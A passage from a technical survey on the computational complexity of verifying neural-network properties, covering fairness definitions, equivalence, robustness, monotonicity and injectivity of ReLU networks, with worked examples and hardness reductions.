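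Fairness through unawareness requires that decisions not use the protected attribute. The lender's network passes, because t is not one of its inputs.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define individual fairness using a distance d that measures how much two people differ for the task at hand. A classifier M gives each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and must satisfy

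for all people x, y: D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is a distance between distributions. With two outcomes, D can simply be the difference between the approval probabilities. The lender's network passes for d = 2|x − x′|, because the slope of p is never more than 2. It fails for d = 2|u − u′|. Two people with u = 0.5 are then at distance 0, but if they belong to different groups, their income scores are 0.5 and 0.3 and their chances of approval are 50% and 10%.

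Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) introduced counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction have the same distribution as it would if they had belonged to another group. The network fails this requirement because an applicant in group 0 with x = 0.5 would have had x = 0.3 in group 1 and received a different prediction.

Group fairness compares whole populations. Its best-known version, statistical or demographic parity, requires equal approval rates, but here the rates are 50% in group 0 and 30% in group 1. These rates also fail the looser "80% rule", a hiring guideline that *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) uses as an example, because 30% is only 60% of 50%.

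The lender could correct for the discrimination by using p(x + 0.2t). This reverses every verdict:

| Test | p(x) | p(x + 0.2t) |
|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | passes | fails |
| Individual fairness, d = 2\|x − x′\| | passes | fails |
| Individual fairness, d = 2\|u − u′\| | fails | passes |
| Counterfactual fairness | fails | passes |
| Approval rates | 50% and 30% | 50% and 50% |

Kusner and colleagues give a similar example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices only by the car's color charges that group more, even without using race. In a linear model, basing the price on both color and race can remove the difference.

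### Ignoring the protected attribute

If a network has no input for the protected attribute, there is nothing to check. If it has one, non-zero weights on that input do not prove that the attribute affects the output. For example, the two-node network from the first section feeds x₂ into both hidden nodes, but its output is x₁ whether x₂ is 0 or 1. Deciding whether the attribute affects the output is the non-interference problem, with the attribute as the secret input.

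Checking whether a two-valued attribute t has any effect is an equivalence problem. Setting t to 0 and to 1 gives two networks on the remaining inputs, and t has no effect exactly when these networks are equivalent.

Conversely, a program that decides non-interference can decide equivalence. Given N₁ and N₂ with one output each, let D(x) = N₁(x) − N₂(x) and build

N(x, t) = |D(x)| − max(0, |D(x)| − t), with t equal to 0 or 1.

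This is the smaller of |D(x)| and t. It is 0 for t = 0, and for t = 1 it is positive exactly where the two networks differ. So the output of N does not depend on t exactly when N₁ and N₂ are equivalent. The compressed network in the section on certificates differs from its original by 0.1 at x = 0.5, so N(0.5, 0) is 0 and N(0.5, 1) is 0.1.

It matters whether the requirement applies to the score or to the decision. For networks with one hidden layer, checking that t never changes the score is in P, because the equivalence test for that depth is fast. Checking that t never changes the decision is coNP-complete. There seems to be no published proof, but the clique network f from the section on exact equivalence provides one. It has one hidden layer and reaches T if a graph has the required clique, and otherwise never exceeds T − 1. Let the lender approve when

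f(x) − 2T + ½ + T·t

is positive. Everyone with t = 0 is refused, since f is at most T. With t = 1 the score is f(x) − T + ½, which is positive for some applicant exactly when there is a clique.

Wurm argues in the 2026 paper that exact non-interference is too strict for trained networks, because a network trained on data in which the secret correlates with anything will usually fail it by a tiny margin. Wurm proposes comparing the sets of outputs that two populations can produce and requiring every output from one population to have a nearby output from the other. This adds a "there is" after the "for all", which raises the upper bound to Π₂ᵖ. A simpler relaxation, which requires that changing t alter each person's score by at most δ, stays in coNP. It is essentially ε-equivalence of the two networks obtained by fixing t.

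### Who counts as similar?

Individual fairness is a Lipschitz condition, so Wurm treats it as a case of global robustness. If the distance d is a multiple of the maximum norm, checking individual fairness is coNP-complete by the argument in the previous section. The coNP upper bound also holds for any other distance that a ReLU network can compute, because the product network can compute the distance along with the two outputs.

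Unawareness is the special case where d is 0 for two people who differ only in the protected attribute and 1 for any other pair. Probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the condition restricts only the pairs at distance 0, which must receive equal predictions.

Dwork and colleagues use probabilities of outcomes, which can avoid the boundary problem from the previous section. A classifier that always gives the same person the same yes-or-no decision has this problem for any d that becomes small for nearby people. An approval probability avoids it by rising gradually.

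Certifying individual fairness is hard because the certificate must cover every possible applicant. For a finite list of people, one can compare every pair, which takes about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 people. Dwork and colleagues show that one can even find the best fair classifier for a list by solving a linear program of polynomial size. Neither method guarantees fairness for an applicant who is not on the list.

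*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) replaces the distance with a yes-or-no rule for similarity. For example, two people are similar if all their categorical attributes except race agree and each numerical attribute differs by at most α. The method certifies one person at a time, using mixed-integer programs to prove that everyone similar to that person gets the same decision. Checking this local property still requires reasoning about infinitely many inputs if α is positive, but if only race may change, it takes just one run of the network for each possible value of race.

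Verification does not settle who should choose the distance. Dwork and colleagues call justifying its availability one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and suggest that a regulator or civil rights organization might provide it. In the loan example, both distances are easy to state, but proving the classifier fair under one does not establish that it is fair under the other.

### Flipping the attribute

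Wurm's version of counterfactual fairness requires x and ι(x) to have the same class, where ι is an affine map that changes the protected attribute and is its own inverse. An activation pattern again certifies a violation, so the property is in coNP.

For hardness, take the violation gadget G of a formula, which is 0 everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable and otherwise reaches 1. Add an input t between 0 and 1, let ι(z, t) = (z, 1 − t), and build a classifier with the outputs

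o₁ = 1 and o₂ = max(0, 2 − 2w), where w = max(0, G(z) + t − 1).

- If the formula is unsatisfiable, then w = max(0, t − 1) = 0 for every permitted t. So o₂ is always 2, every input is in class 2, and the classifier is fair.
- If the formula is satisfiable, some z has G(z) = 1. At t = 1, w is 1 and o₂ is 0, so the input is in class 1. At t = 0, w is 0 and o₂ is 2, so the input is in class 2. The classifier is unfair.

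Deciding this kind of fairness is therefore coNP-complete. For the three-clause formula in the section on exact equivalence, the classifier behaves as follows:

| z | G(z) | o₂ at t = 1 | o₂ at t = 0 | Same class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | no |
| (0.9, 0.7) | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2 | yes |
| (½, ½) | 0 | 2 | 2 | yes |

One map can swap only two values of an attribute. For an attribute with k categories, k − 1 checks are enough if every combination of category and other features is permitted. Each check swaps the first category with one of the others. If all the checks succeed, changing the category never changes the class when the other features stay the same.

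### Hidden causes and averages

If ι changes only the attribute, Wurm's condition tests whether the decision ignores that attribute. The definition in Kusner and colleagues' *Counterfactual Fairness* is broader. It starts from a causal model, in which hidden causes U and a set of equations determine every observed feature. To find what would have happened to a person in another group, one

1. infers how likely each value of the hidden causes is, given what is known about the person,
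2. sets the protected attribute to its new value,
3. recomputes everything that depends on it.

A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for all observed features x, attribute values a and a′, and outcomes y,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

The left side is the probability of the prediction with the person's actual attribute, and the right side is its probability with the attribute changed to a′.

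Some causal models fit Wurm's condition if ι may also change other features. In the loan example, the observed x and t determine u, so changing groups corresponds to the affine map

ι(x, t) = (x + 0.4t − 0.2, 1 − t).

Applying ι twice returns the original input. If the lender approves exactly when p(x) is at least ½, it approves the applicant (0.5, 0) but refuses (0.3, 1), the applicant that ι maps them to. With the map (x, t) ↦ (x, 1 − t) instead, the same classifier passes. Wurm states the problem for a map acting on the protected coordinate, but the proof of the upper bound works for any affine map.

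Often the data do not determine the hidden causes. Suppose only half of employers discriminate, so that x = u − 0.2·t·v, where v is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For an applicant in group 0 with x = 0.5, we know that u = 0.5, but we don't know v. In group 1, their score would have been 0.3 or 0.5, each with probability ½, so their probability of approval would fall from 1 to ½, which violates the definition.

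If a classifier makes a fixed decision from observed features alone, the left side of the equation is always 0 or 1. The right side can match it only if every value of the hidden causes consistent with the data leads to the same decision, so averaging over those values can't cancel out an unfair change.

Suppose the hidden causes take finitely many values, each with positive probability whatever the attribute's value, and small ReLU networks compute the causal equations. The definition then becomes a single "for all" statement over hidden causes and pairs of attribute values, and checking it is in coNP. It is also coNP-hard, because Wurm's construction works when the hidden causes are 0/1 values used directly as the features z. With continuous hidden causes, the "for all" version is slightly stricter than the original definition because it also counts violations with probability zero.

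Averages do matter for predictors that use the hidden causes. Both sides of the equation can then lie strictly between 0 and 1, and comparing them becomes a counting problem. The comparison is unnecessary if a predictor uses only variables that the protected attribute does not influence, directly or indirectly. Kusner and colleagues prove that such a predictor is counterfactually fair, and one can check the condition by following the arrows in the causal graph. Their training method builds predictors that meet it, using estimates of the hidden causes.

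There seems to be no published complexity class for the full definition. The nearest result, in *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022), covers computing counterfactual probabilities in a fully specified model. The usual method joins two copies of the model, one for the real world and one for the imagined world, much like a product network. If the original graph has treewidth w (a measure of how far it is from being a tree), the combined graph has treewidth at most 2w + 1. So counterfactual questions are tractable whenever the treewidth is small enough to make ordinary questions tractable.

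A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change that would reverse a decision. Complexity results on computing these explanations do not fill the gap because they all leave out causal models, according to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026).

A proof of counterfactual fairness also depends on the right causal model. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) explains that any counterfactual can be computed if all the causal model's parameters are known, including the distribution of the hidden causes. Otherwise, the data may not determine the counterfactual.

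### Constraints between features

Changing one feature can produce an impossible person. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, give the example of a bonus rule

(m ∧ g) ∨ (f ∧ g),

where m and f record whether an employee is male or female and g whether they met their goals. If exactly one of m and f is true, the rule is the same as g and ignores sex. But a test that changes only m compares real employees with people who are neither male nor female, and reports unfairness.

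The natural solution is constrained unawareness, which requires that any two possible people who agree on all unprotected features get the same decision. For classifiers with finitely many values per feature and a fast way to compute decisions, Cooper and Bousdira prove that checking this is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because a violating pair is a short certificate that the classifier fails. To prove hardness, they take a DNF formula Φ and one protected feature x₀. The classifier outputs 1 if x₀ is 1 and the value of Φ otherwise, so it ignores x₀ exactly when Φ is always true. The hardness proof uses no constraints on which people are possible, so the classifier alone is enough to make the problem hard.

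Constraints can also make the test pass when it should not. Suppose a protected feature a is true exactly when b and c differ, and the classifier outputs a. Since b and c determine a, no two people can differ only in a. The test has no pair to compare, so the classifier passes even though it decides entirely by the protected feature.

Cooper and Bousdira therefore look at the reasons for each decision. An explanation is a minimal set of a person's feature values that guarantees the same decision for every possible person who shares them. They discard an explanation if another one covers all the same people and more. For someone with a and b true and c false, the value of a is an explanation that covers two possible people. The values of b and c together are also an explanation, but they cover only one of those people, so the only explanation left is the one that uses the protected feature,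 a.

A classifier is existentially fair if every decision has at least one surviving explanation without protected features. It is universally fair if no surviving explanation contains a protected feature. For example, an adoption agency might approve a couple only if both partners are the same race as the child, where whether the partners share a race is a protected feature. Every refusal has a surviving explanation without protected features, such as one partner not sharing the child's race. But the rule also refuses every mixed-race couple, so "the partners are of different races" is another surviving explanation for those refusals. The rule is therefore existentially but not universally fair.

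| Test | No constraints linking protected and unprotected features | Any constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained unawareness | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Universal fairness | coNP-complete | in Π₃ᵖ |
| Existential fairness | coNP-complete | in Π₄ᵖ |

The three tests are equivalent when no constraints link the two kinds of features. Such constraints make it necessary to compare explanations, which adds quantifiers. Universal fairness fails when there is a person and an unfair explanation such that, for every rival explanation, there is a possible person who rules the rival out. Because a failure has this "there is, for all, there is" form, the property itself is in Π₃ᵖ. Existential fairness requires every person to have a fair explanation whose rivals are all ruled out in this way, which puts another "for all" in front of the same pattern.

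These are only upper bounds. Existential fairness drops to coNP-complete when the constraints are what Cooper and Bousdira call loose. Constraints are not loose if some person's unprotected features together determine the value of a protected feature and other people share that value. Checking for looseness is in Π₂ᵖ, but it depends only on the constraints, so one check is enough for all classifiers that use the same features.

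### Decision trees and other simple classifiers

Without constraints between features, unawareness is easy to check for a decision tree. For every pair of leaves with different decisions, the checker compares the conditions on unprotected features along their two paths. If the conditions are compatible, two people can have the same unprotected features and receive different decisions. A tree with 100 leaves has at most 4,950 such pairs. With constraints, the checker must also establish for each pair that two such people can exist, which can be as hard as satisfiability.

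Checking rule lists is coNP-complete, even though they look just as simple. A rule list applies the first rule whose condition holds, so it can represent Cooper and Bousdira's hard classifier with one rule for x₀ and one for each term of the DNF formula.

Even a points system can be hard to check. Suppose three yes-or-no features are worth 3, 5 and 6 points and the protected attribute is worth 1. With a pass mark of 9, an applicant with the first two features has 8 points, so the attribute decides the outcome. If the pass mark is 11, the attribute would matter only to someone with exactly 10 points from the other features, and no combination gives 10. In general, deciding whether the attribute can matter means deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a target, so checking unawareness is coNP-complete when the points can be large. When the points are small whole numbers, a program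 can list all the possible totals.

Individual fairness is easier to certify for some representations of a classifier, such as an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), which tests yes-or-no features in a fixed order and merges identical parts. Fixing the protected attribute at each of its two values gives two diagrams that can be compared quickly. But converting a classifier to an OBDD may be hard, because the diagram for a complicated classifier can be exponentially large.

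Such diagrams also show the difference between a biased decision and a biased classifier. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) calls a decision biased if changing only protected features would change it, and a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision. Without constraints, a decision is biased exactly when every explanation for it contains a protected feature. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) gives the example of an admissions classifier with five features, one of which, coming from a rich hometown, is protected. The decision on an applicant named Robin is unbiased, but some of its explanations mention the hometown, which proves that the classifier is biased for or against another applicant.

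### Group fairness and counting

A single pair of applicants can show that a classifier violates unawareness, individual fairness or Wurm's version of counterfactual fairness. Statistical parity compares the share of each group that the classifier approves, so no single pair can refute it, and checking it also requires a population model, which is a probability distribution over applicants.

The complexity class #P contains problems of counting solutions, such as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. The related class PP contains yes-or-no problems, such as deciding whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula. PP includes both NP and coNP, and Toda's 1991 theorem implies that if every problem in PP could be solved in polynomial time, so could every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

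*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting the inputs that violate a property of a ReLU network is #P-complete, using a reduction that preserves the number of solutions. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, show that counting is hard even for networks with one input and three nodes per layer. They encode a truth assignment in the base-4 digits of the input, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so (true, false) becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 0.4375. Among the inputs that encode assignments, counting those with output 0 is #P-complete, and deciding whether more than half have output 0 is PP-complete. It is open whether both results extend to all real inputs between 0 and 1 for networks of small fixed width.

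Neither paper mentions group fairness in these results, and Wurm lists the counting version of demographic parity as open. For yes-or-no features, a short reduction shows that it is hard. Let n features be independent coin flips, let a be the first feature, and let b be the value of a Boolean formula on all n features. A ReLU network can compute b step by step, and then output

max(0, a − t) + max(0, b + t − 1).

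This equals a for group 0 and b for group 1. If 1 means approval, the approval rate in group 0 is exactly ½, and the rate in group 1 is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. Deciding whether group 1's approval rate is at least as high as group 0's is therefore PP-hard. Exact parity holds only if exactly half the assignments satisfy the formula, which is coNP-hard to check. The same network applies to Kusner's definition for predictors that use hidden causes, if we treat the n features as hidden.

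For continuous features, the approval rate is a volume. The reduction still works if the features are uniformly distributed over the unit cube and the network first rounds each one to 0 or 1. The network can round with ramps so steep that they give wrong values on less than 2⁻ⁿ⁻² of the cube, so the exact approval rate determines the number of satisfying assignments.

*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) describes FairSquare, a tool that has proved or disproved group fairness for decision trees, linear classifiers and small ReLU networks. According to *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017), FairSquare covers the relevant regions with boxes, adds up their probabilities, and tightens its bounds on the ratio of approval rates until it finds a proof or runs out of time. Decision trees can be much easier to check if the features are independent within each group, because one can multiply the probabilities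 along each path and add up the results for the leaves that approve.

The hard cases are those where a tiny difference in rates decides the answer. If a small error is acceptable, random sampling works without any access to the network's weights. By a standard bound, about 18,500 random members of a group are enough to estimate its approval rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however large the network is. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, likewise give an estimate of statistical parity with error ε from a number of queries that grows as 1/ε². (Their NP-completeness theorem concerns a step in their method, finding a model's large Fourier coefficients, rather than parity itself.)

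Sampling gives no comparable guarantee for individual fairness, because the people a classifier treats unfairly may be too rare to appear in the sample. Statistical parity doesn't guarantee individual fairness either. A lender could approve the most creditworthy 30% of one group and a random 30% of another. Approval rates would be equal, but many good applicants in the second group would be rejected while weaker ones were approved.

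One response is to require parity for many overlapping subgroups. If each subgroup is defined by requiring, excluding or ignoring each of 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, subgroups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) proves that finding a subgroup that a classifier treats unequally is computationally equivalent to agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that fits noisy labels nearly as well as possible. This is hard in the worst case, even for subgroups defined by simple combinations of attributes like these. The approval rate of any one large subgroup is easy to estimate, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the most unequally treated subgroup in general.

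## Are these properties harder to check than local robustness?

Equivalence, monotonicity, global robustness and Wurm's version of fairness are coNP-complete for ReLU networks, as is local robustness, so they are no harder by complexity class. For networks with one hidden layer, exact equivalence is easier to check than local robustness. But problems in the same complexity class can take very different amounts of work. Checking a property that compares two independent inputs can involve far more cases than checking the region around one input.

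### A chain of reductions

Wurm's 2024 paper links four of these problems by polynomial-time reductions:

1. From global robustness to equivalence. Build a network with inputs x and y that turns each yᵢ into a shift between −ε and ε, namely sᵢ = ε·(2·max(0, yᵢ) − 2·max(0, yᵢ − 1) − 1). It runs the original network N on x and on x + s, and outputs the amount, if any, by which the difference between the results exceeds δ. N is globally robust exactly when this new network is equivalent to one that always outputs 0. (The published formula lacks a factor of 2, so it covers only shifts up to ε/2.)
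2. From equivalence to classification robustness. Run N₁ and N₂ on the same input, and output N₁(x) − N₂(x), N₂(x) − N₁(x) and the constant 0. No output exceeds the constant on any input exactly when the networks are equivalent. Equivalence thus becomes robustness of the constant's class around the origin, with an infinite radius.
3. From classification robustness to input-output verification. This is the translation from the first section, with a box of inputs and the condition that the given class wins.

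The first problem in the chain is coNP-hard and the last is in coNP, so all four are coNP-complete. Wurm also lists a local Lipschitz bound as coNP-complete, but the proof has the same gap as the proof for the global bound. The violation gadget fixes it in the same way if the bound L = 1 is checked around the all-½ input.

The second step uses an infinite radius, so its check covers every input and is "local" only in a loose sense, but a finite radius is enough. If two networks differ anywhere, they differ at an input with polynomially many digits, so one can compute a radius r guaranteed to include such an input. Multiplying the first-layer weights by r/ε then makes the network behave on a box of radius ε as it did on the box of radius r. Local robustness is therefore hard to check at every radius.

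The chain is an inefficient way to verify a property. For the two-node network from the first section, the first step produces 14 hidden nodes in three layers: four to compute the shifts, four to carry x forward, four for the two runs and two for the excess over δ. A product network with linear conditions on its inputs needs only four hidden nodes in one layer. Wurm's 2026 paper adds that such reductions compare how hard properties are to verify, not what they mean. Monotonicity, fairness and interval verification are still different specifications, and each needs its own software to translate it for the solver.

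### One hidden layer reverses the order

With one hidden layer, exact equivalence is in P, but bounding a single output is coNP-hard. The network R from the first section shows this hardness for inputs in the unit cube. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2025) reports it for a general class of input domains. In the full paper, Froese and colleagues prove it for every domain that contains an open set, however small, and for every bound t.

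Their networks come from graphs whose edges have positive or negative weights. Each vertex i has an input xᵢ, and the network computes

φ(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ·|xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the sum runs over the edges and each edge takes two ReLU nodes. If we split the vertices into two groups and set xᵢ to 1 in one group and 0 in the other, φ(x) is the total weight of the edges between the groups. For any other input, φ(x) is a sum of such totals, each multiplied by the gap between two neighbouring input values. So φ is positive somewhere exactly when some split has a positive total, and deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete.

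Take three vertices and the function

φ(x) = 3|x₁ − x₂| − 2|x₁ − x₃| − 2|x₂ − x₃|.

Separating vertex 1 from the others gives a total of 3 − 2 = 1, so φ(1, 0, 0) = 1. At (5, 2, 0), the gap of 3 separates vertex 1, and the gap of 2 separates vertex 3, whose total is −4, so φ(5, 2, 0) = 3·1 + 2·(−4) = −5. If the first weight is 1 instead of 3, the three possible splits have totals −1, −1 and −4, so φ is never positive.

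Multiplying x by a positive number multiplies φ(x) by the same number. So if φ is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to the origin, and restricting the inputs to a small box around the origin does not make the problem easier.

The same network can be used to prove that local robustness is coNP-complete with one hidden layer, for every radius ε. The proof uses integer weights and a classifier with outputs ε and φ(x − x̄). At x̄ these outputs are ε and 0, so the classifier puts x̄ in class 1. Within distance ε of x̄, φ(x − x̄) reaches at least 2ε if some split has a positive total, and otherwise never exceeds 0. The classifier is therefore robust at x̄ exactly when no split has a positive total.

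The equivalence test cannot answer this question. It shows that φ differs from the zero network whether the first weight is 3 or 1, because each edge with a non-zero weight leaves a kink where xᵢ = xⱼ. As with monotonicity, the answer depends on how all the contributions combine, so testing each kink separately is not enough.

An extra layer turns one question into the other, because

max(0, f(x) − t) = 0 for all x exactly when f(x) ≤ t for all x.

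Checking a bound on a network's output therefore amounts to checking equivalence for a network with one more hidden layer. This explains why output bounds become hard to check at one hidden layer and equivalence at two. Stargalla and colleagues note that applying this step to the networks of Froese and colleagues gives another proof that equivalence is hard at two hidden layers.

Allowing a tolerance makes equivalence harder to check for networks with one hidden layer. The clique network f from the section on exact equivalence is never negative, and its maximum is T with a clique and at most T − 1 without one. So its output stays within T − ½ of the zero network's on every input exactly when there is no clique. Rescaling the output gives the same result for every ε, so ε-equivalence is coNP-complete at this depth. Top-1 equivalence is also coNP-complete, since a classifier with outputs T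 − ½ and f(x) always chooses class 1 exactly when there is no clique.

Convexity behaves like exact equivalence. In their paper on parameterized hardness, Froese and colleagues show that checking convexity becomes hard at two hidden layers. The networks in their proof are bounded, and a bounded function on all real inputs is convex only if it is constant, so checking whether these networks are convex amounts to checking whether they are constant.

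| Property | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equivalence | in P | coNP-complete |
| Convexity | in P | coNP-hard |
| Upper bound on one output | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Local robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| ε-equivalence, Top-1 equivalence | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Monotonicity, global ε-δ robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

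### How many regions a check has to cover

A verifier can check one activation region with a few linear programs, so the number of regions gives a rough measure of the work.

In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each hidden node has its kink along a line. A set of n lines divides the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions, so 20 nodes give at most 211. Comparing two 20-node networks on the same input puts 40 lines in one plane, which gives at most 821 regions. If a property instead compares one 20-node network's outputs on two independent inputs, x and x′, every region for x can combine with every region for x′, giving up to 211² = 44,521 combinations.

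| Check | Free input values | Regions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness, in a box that three of the lines cross | 2 | 7 |
| Upper bound on one output, all inputs | 2 | 211 |
| Equivalence of two networks | 2 | 821 |
| Monotonicity in x₁, comparing two runs | 3 | 8,421 |
| Two independent inputs | 4 | 44,521 |

For monotonicity, the two runs share x₂, so the 40 kinks are planes in a three-dimensional space. Three planes from the same run never meet at a single point, so the planes divide the space into at most 1 + 40 + 780 + 7,600 = 8,421 regions.

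For a verifier that goes through the regions one by one, these differences decide how long the check takes.

The counts apply only to methods of this kind. The hyperplane test for exact equivalence examines at most 40 lines instead of 821 regions. The slope test for monotonicity uses one copy of the network, so it examines 211 regions instead of 8,421. For global robustness with a small ε, many of the 44,521 combinations can be ruled out because their regions are too far apart.

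### Why local checks do not add up to a global one

Proving a global property by checking local robustness at enough points can take an impractical number of checks. Suppose a network has ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, and each check covers a box of radius 0.05. Such a box has sides of length 0.1 and fills 10⁻¹⁰ of the domain, so covering the domain takes 10 billion checks, or about 116 days at a thousandth of a second each. With a radius of 0.01, it would take 50¹⁰ checks, or about 10¹⁷, and about three million years. Checking 10,000 test points with the larger radius covers at most a millionth of the domain.

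Activation regions can divide the domain into far fewer pieces than boxes do. One hidden layer of 20 nodes divides a ten-dimensional space into at most 616,666 regions, because each region extends as far as the network stays affine. The boxes all have the same size, even where the network computes the same affine function across several of them.

For classification, a complete cover also has the boundary problem. If there are no ties, some checks must fail for any classifier that uses more than one class. For example, if the class changes at x₁ = 0.52, a tenth of the 10 billion checks fail.

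For ε-δ robustness, local checks can prove the global property if they overlap. Suppose every input is within ε of some fixed point, and the output changes by at most δ/2 within radius 2ε of each fixed point. If x and x′ are at most ε apart, some fixed point is within 2ε of both, so their outputs differ by at most δ. However, the bound this proves can be weaker than the true one. In the two-node network from the first section, the outputs of inputs at most ε apart never differ by more than 2ε, but near some fixed points the output changes by 4ε within radius 2ε, so this method can only prove δ = 8ε. If one of the local checks fails, the global property may still hold.

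Equivalence is easier to split into smaller checks because it compares two networks on one input at a time. If a set of boxes covers the domain and the networks agree on every box, they agree on the whole domain. Checking each network's robustness separately is not enough to show that they agree. For example, a classifier that always chooses class 1 and one that always chooses class 2 are both robust everywhere but never agree.

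### Networks with few inputs

If the number of inputs and the number of hidden layers are fixed, the region-listing algorithm of Froese and colleagues allows both local and global checks in polynomial time. A verifier can use the same list of regions to check output bounds, equivalence and Lipschitz constants. A property of two independent input points requires checking pairs of regions, which doubles the exponent in the bound w^{kd} (for d inputs and k hidden layers of w nodes). With one hidden layer of 50 nodes and five inputs, the bound is about 310 million, and its square is about 10¹⁷.

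The same paper gives evidence that the exponent has to grow with d, for local checks as well as global ones. Bounding the output of a network with k hidden layers is W[k]-hard in the number of inputs. Researchers expect each class in the sequence W[1], W[2] and so on to be strictly larger than the one before. Deciding whether a network computes a non-zero function is W[k − 1]-hard for k ≥ 2, so the hardness result for equivalence again needs one more layer to reach the same class. For two or more hidden layers, the proof uses the d inputs to specify which d variables of a logical formula are true. The first hidden layer decodes the inputs, and the later layers evaluate the formula's "and"s and "or"s level by level.

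Bounding a network's output is still hard when all biases are zero. These networks scale in the same way as φ, so restricting the check to a small box around one input does not remove the dependence on d.

If the depth is unlimited, even one input is enough to make both output bounds and equivalence coNP-hard. The proof packs a list of variables into the digits of a single number. With ten variables numbered 0 to 9, the input 274 means that variables 2, 7 and 4 are true. To read the first digit, the first hidden layer computes

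max(0, 2(x − 100a) + 1) − max(0, 2(x − 100a))

for each a from 1 to 9. This is 0 up to x = 100a − ½ and 1 from x = 100a onwards. At x = 274 it is 1 for a = 1 and a = 2 only, so the nine values add up to 2. The next layer reads the 7 from 274 − 200 = 74 in the same way, and so on. The remaining layers evaluate the formula. Inputs that are not whole numbers can produce fractional digits, but these cannot cause a false positive, because the part that evaluates the formula has no positive output on any real input if no suitable assignment exists.

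Having few inputs helps more with checking whether a single ReLU layer is injective, a global property, than with checking local output bounds. Checking injectivity is coNP-complete in general, but Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that searches at most about (d + 1)^d branches for d inputs, however many nodes the layer has. The algorithm looks for a region where the weight vectors of the active nodes have rank below d. At each step, Helly's theorem on intersections of convex sets lets it narrow the choice to d + 1 nodes, at least one of which must be active in any such region. Each choice adds an independent weight vector, so the search ends after at most d choices. For five inputs and 1,000 nodes, there are at most about 7,800 branches, while a one-hidden-layer network of that size can have about 8 trillion regions. This advantage disappears with a second hidden layer, because deciding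 whether the network is not injective is then W[1]-hard in the number of inputs.

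## Which global properties are harder than coNP?

A property that quantifies over inputs can be harder than coNP only if it mixes "for all" with "there is". Injectivity and inversion resistance use only "for all" and are coNP-complete. Surjectivity mixes the two, but it is NP-complete for networks with one output. Deciding whether some patch of pixels makes a network assign the same class to every image is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The literature seems to contain only upper bounds for deciding whether every input is vulnerable to attack and whether two populations produce nearly the same outputs, but an extension of the proof for patches shows that both problems are Π₂ᵖ-complete.

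### Alternation gives only an upper bound

By Sontag's theorem, a "there is, for all" property of a ReLU network is in Σ₂ᵖ and a "for all, there is" property is in Π₂ᵖ, but either kind may be easier than these upper bounds suggest. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) gives an example for classifiers with 0/1 features. A set of features is sufficient if their values determine the class, whatever the other features are. Deciding whether there is a sufficient set of at most k features is coNP-complete, even though the question has the form "there is a set such that for all inputs".

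This is because there is only one minimal sufficient set. A feature matters if changing it alone changes the class of some input. Every sufficient set must contain all the features that matter. Those features are also sufficient by themselves, because changing the others one at a time never changes the class. The answer is therefore "no" exactly when at least k + 1 features matter, and one input for each of k + 1 such features is enough to prove it.

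The local version of the problem is to find a small set of a given input's feature values that guarantees the input's class. An input can have exponentially many minimal sets of this kind. For the classifier "x₁ or x₂" and the input (1, 1), either feature value is enough by itself, so changing only one of them has no effect. Bassan and colleagues report that this local problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks, so it is harder than the global one.

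Another local question is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove that, when all numbers have a fixed precision, it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether some permitted choice of parameters makes a ReLU classifier robust at a single input.

### Injectivity

Injectivity matters when one needs to recover a network's input from its output, as in some generative models. Its definition has a single "for all" block:

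for all x, x′: if N(x) = N(x′), then x = x′.

Froese and colleagues (2024) showed that checking injectivity is in coNP for a single ReLU layer, but left the question open for deeper networks. The activation-pattern certificate works for networks of any depth. It certifies that two different inputs x and x′ have the same output by giving an activation pattern for each copy of the network and a coordinate in which x is larger than x′.

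The hardness proof starts from a directed graph. Each vertex i has an input xᵢ, except the last vertex, whose value is fixed at 0. The network has a node max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) for each edge from i to j. A node is inactive if its edge leads from a lower value to a higher one, so the inactive edges cannot form a cycle. If the active edges do not connect all the vertices, one can add the same small number to every input in a part that does not contain the last vertex. This changes no active difference, so two different inputs to the network have the same output. If the active edges do connect all the vertices, their differences and the fixed 0 determine every input.

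The layer therefore fails to be injective exactly when one can disconnect the graph by removing a set of arrows that contains no cycle. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard, so deciding injectivity is coNP-complete.

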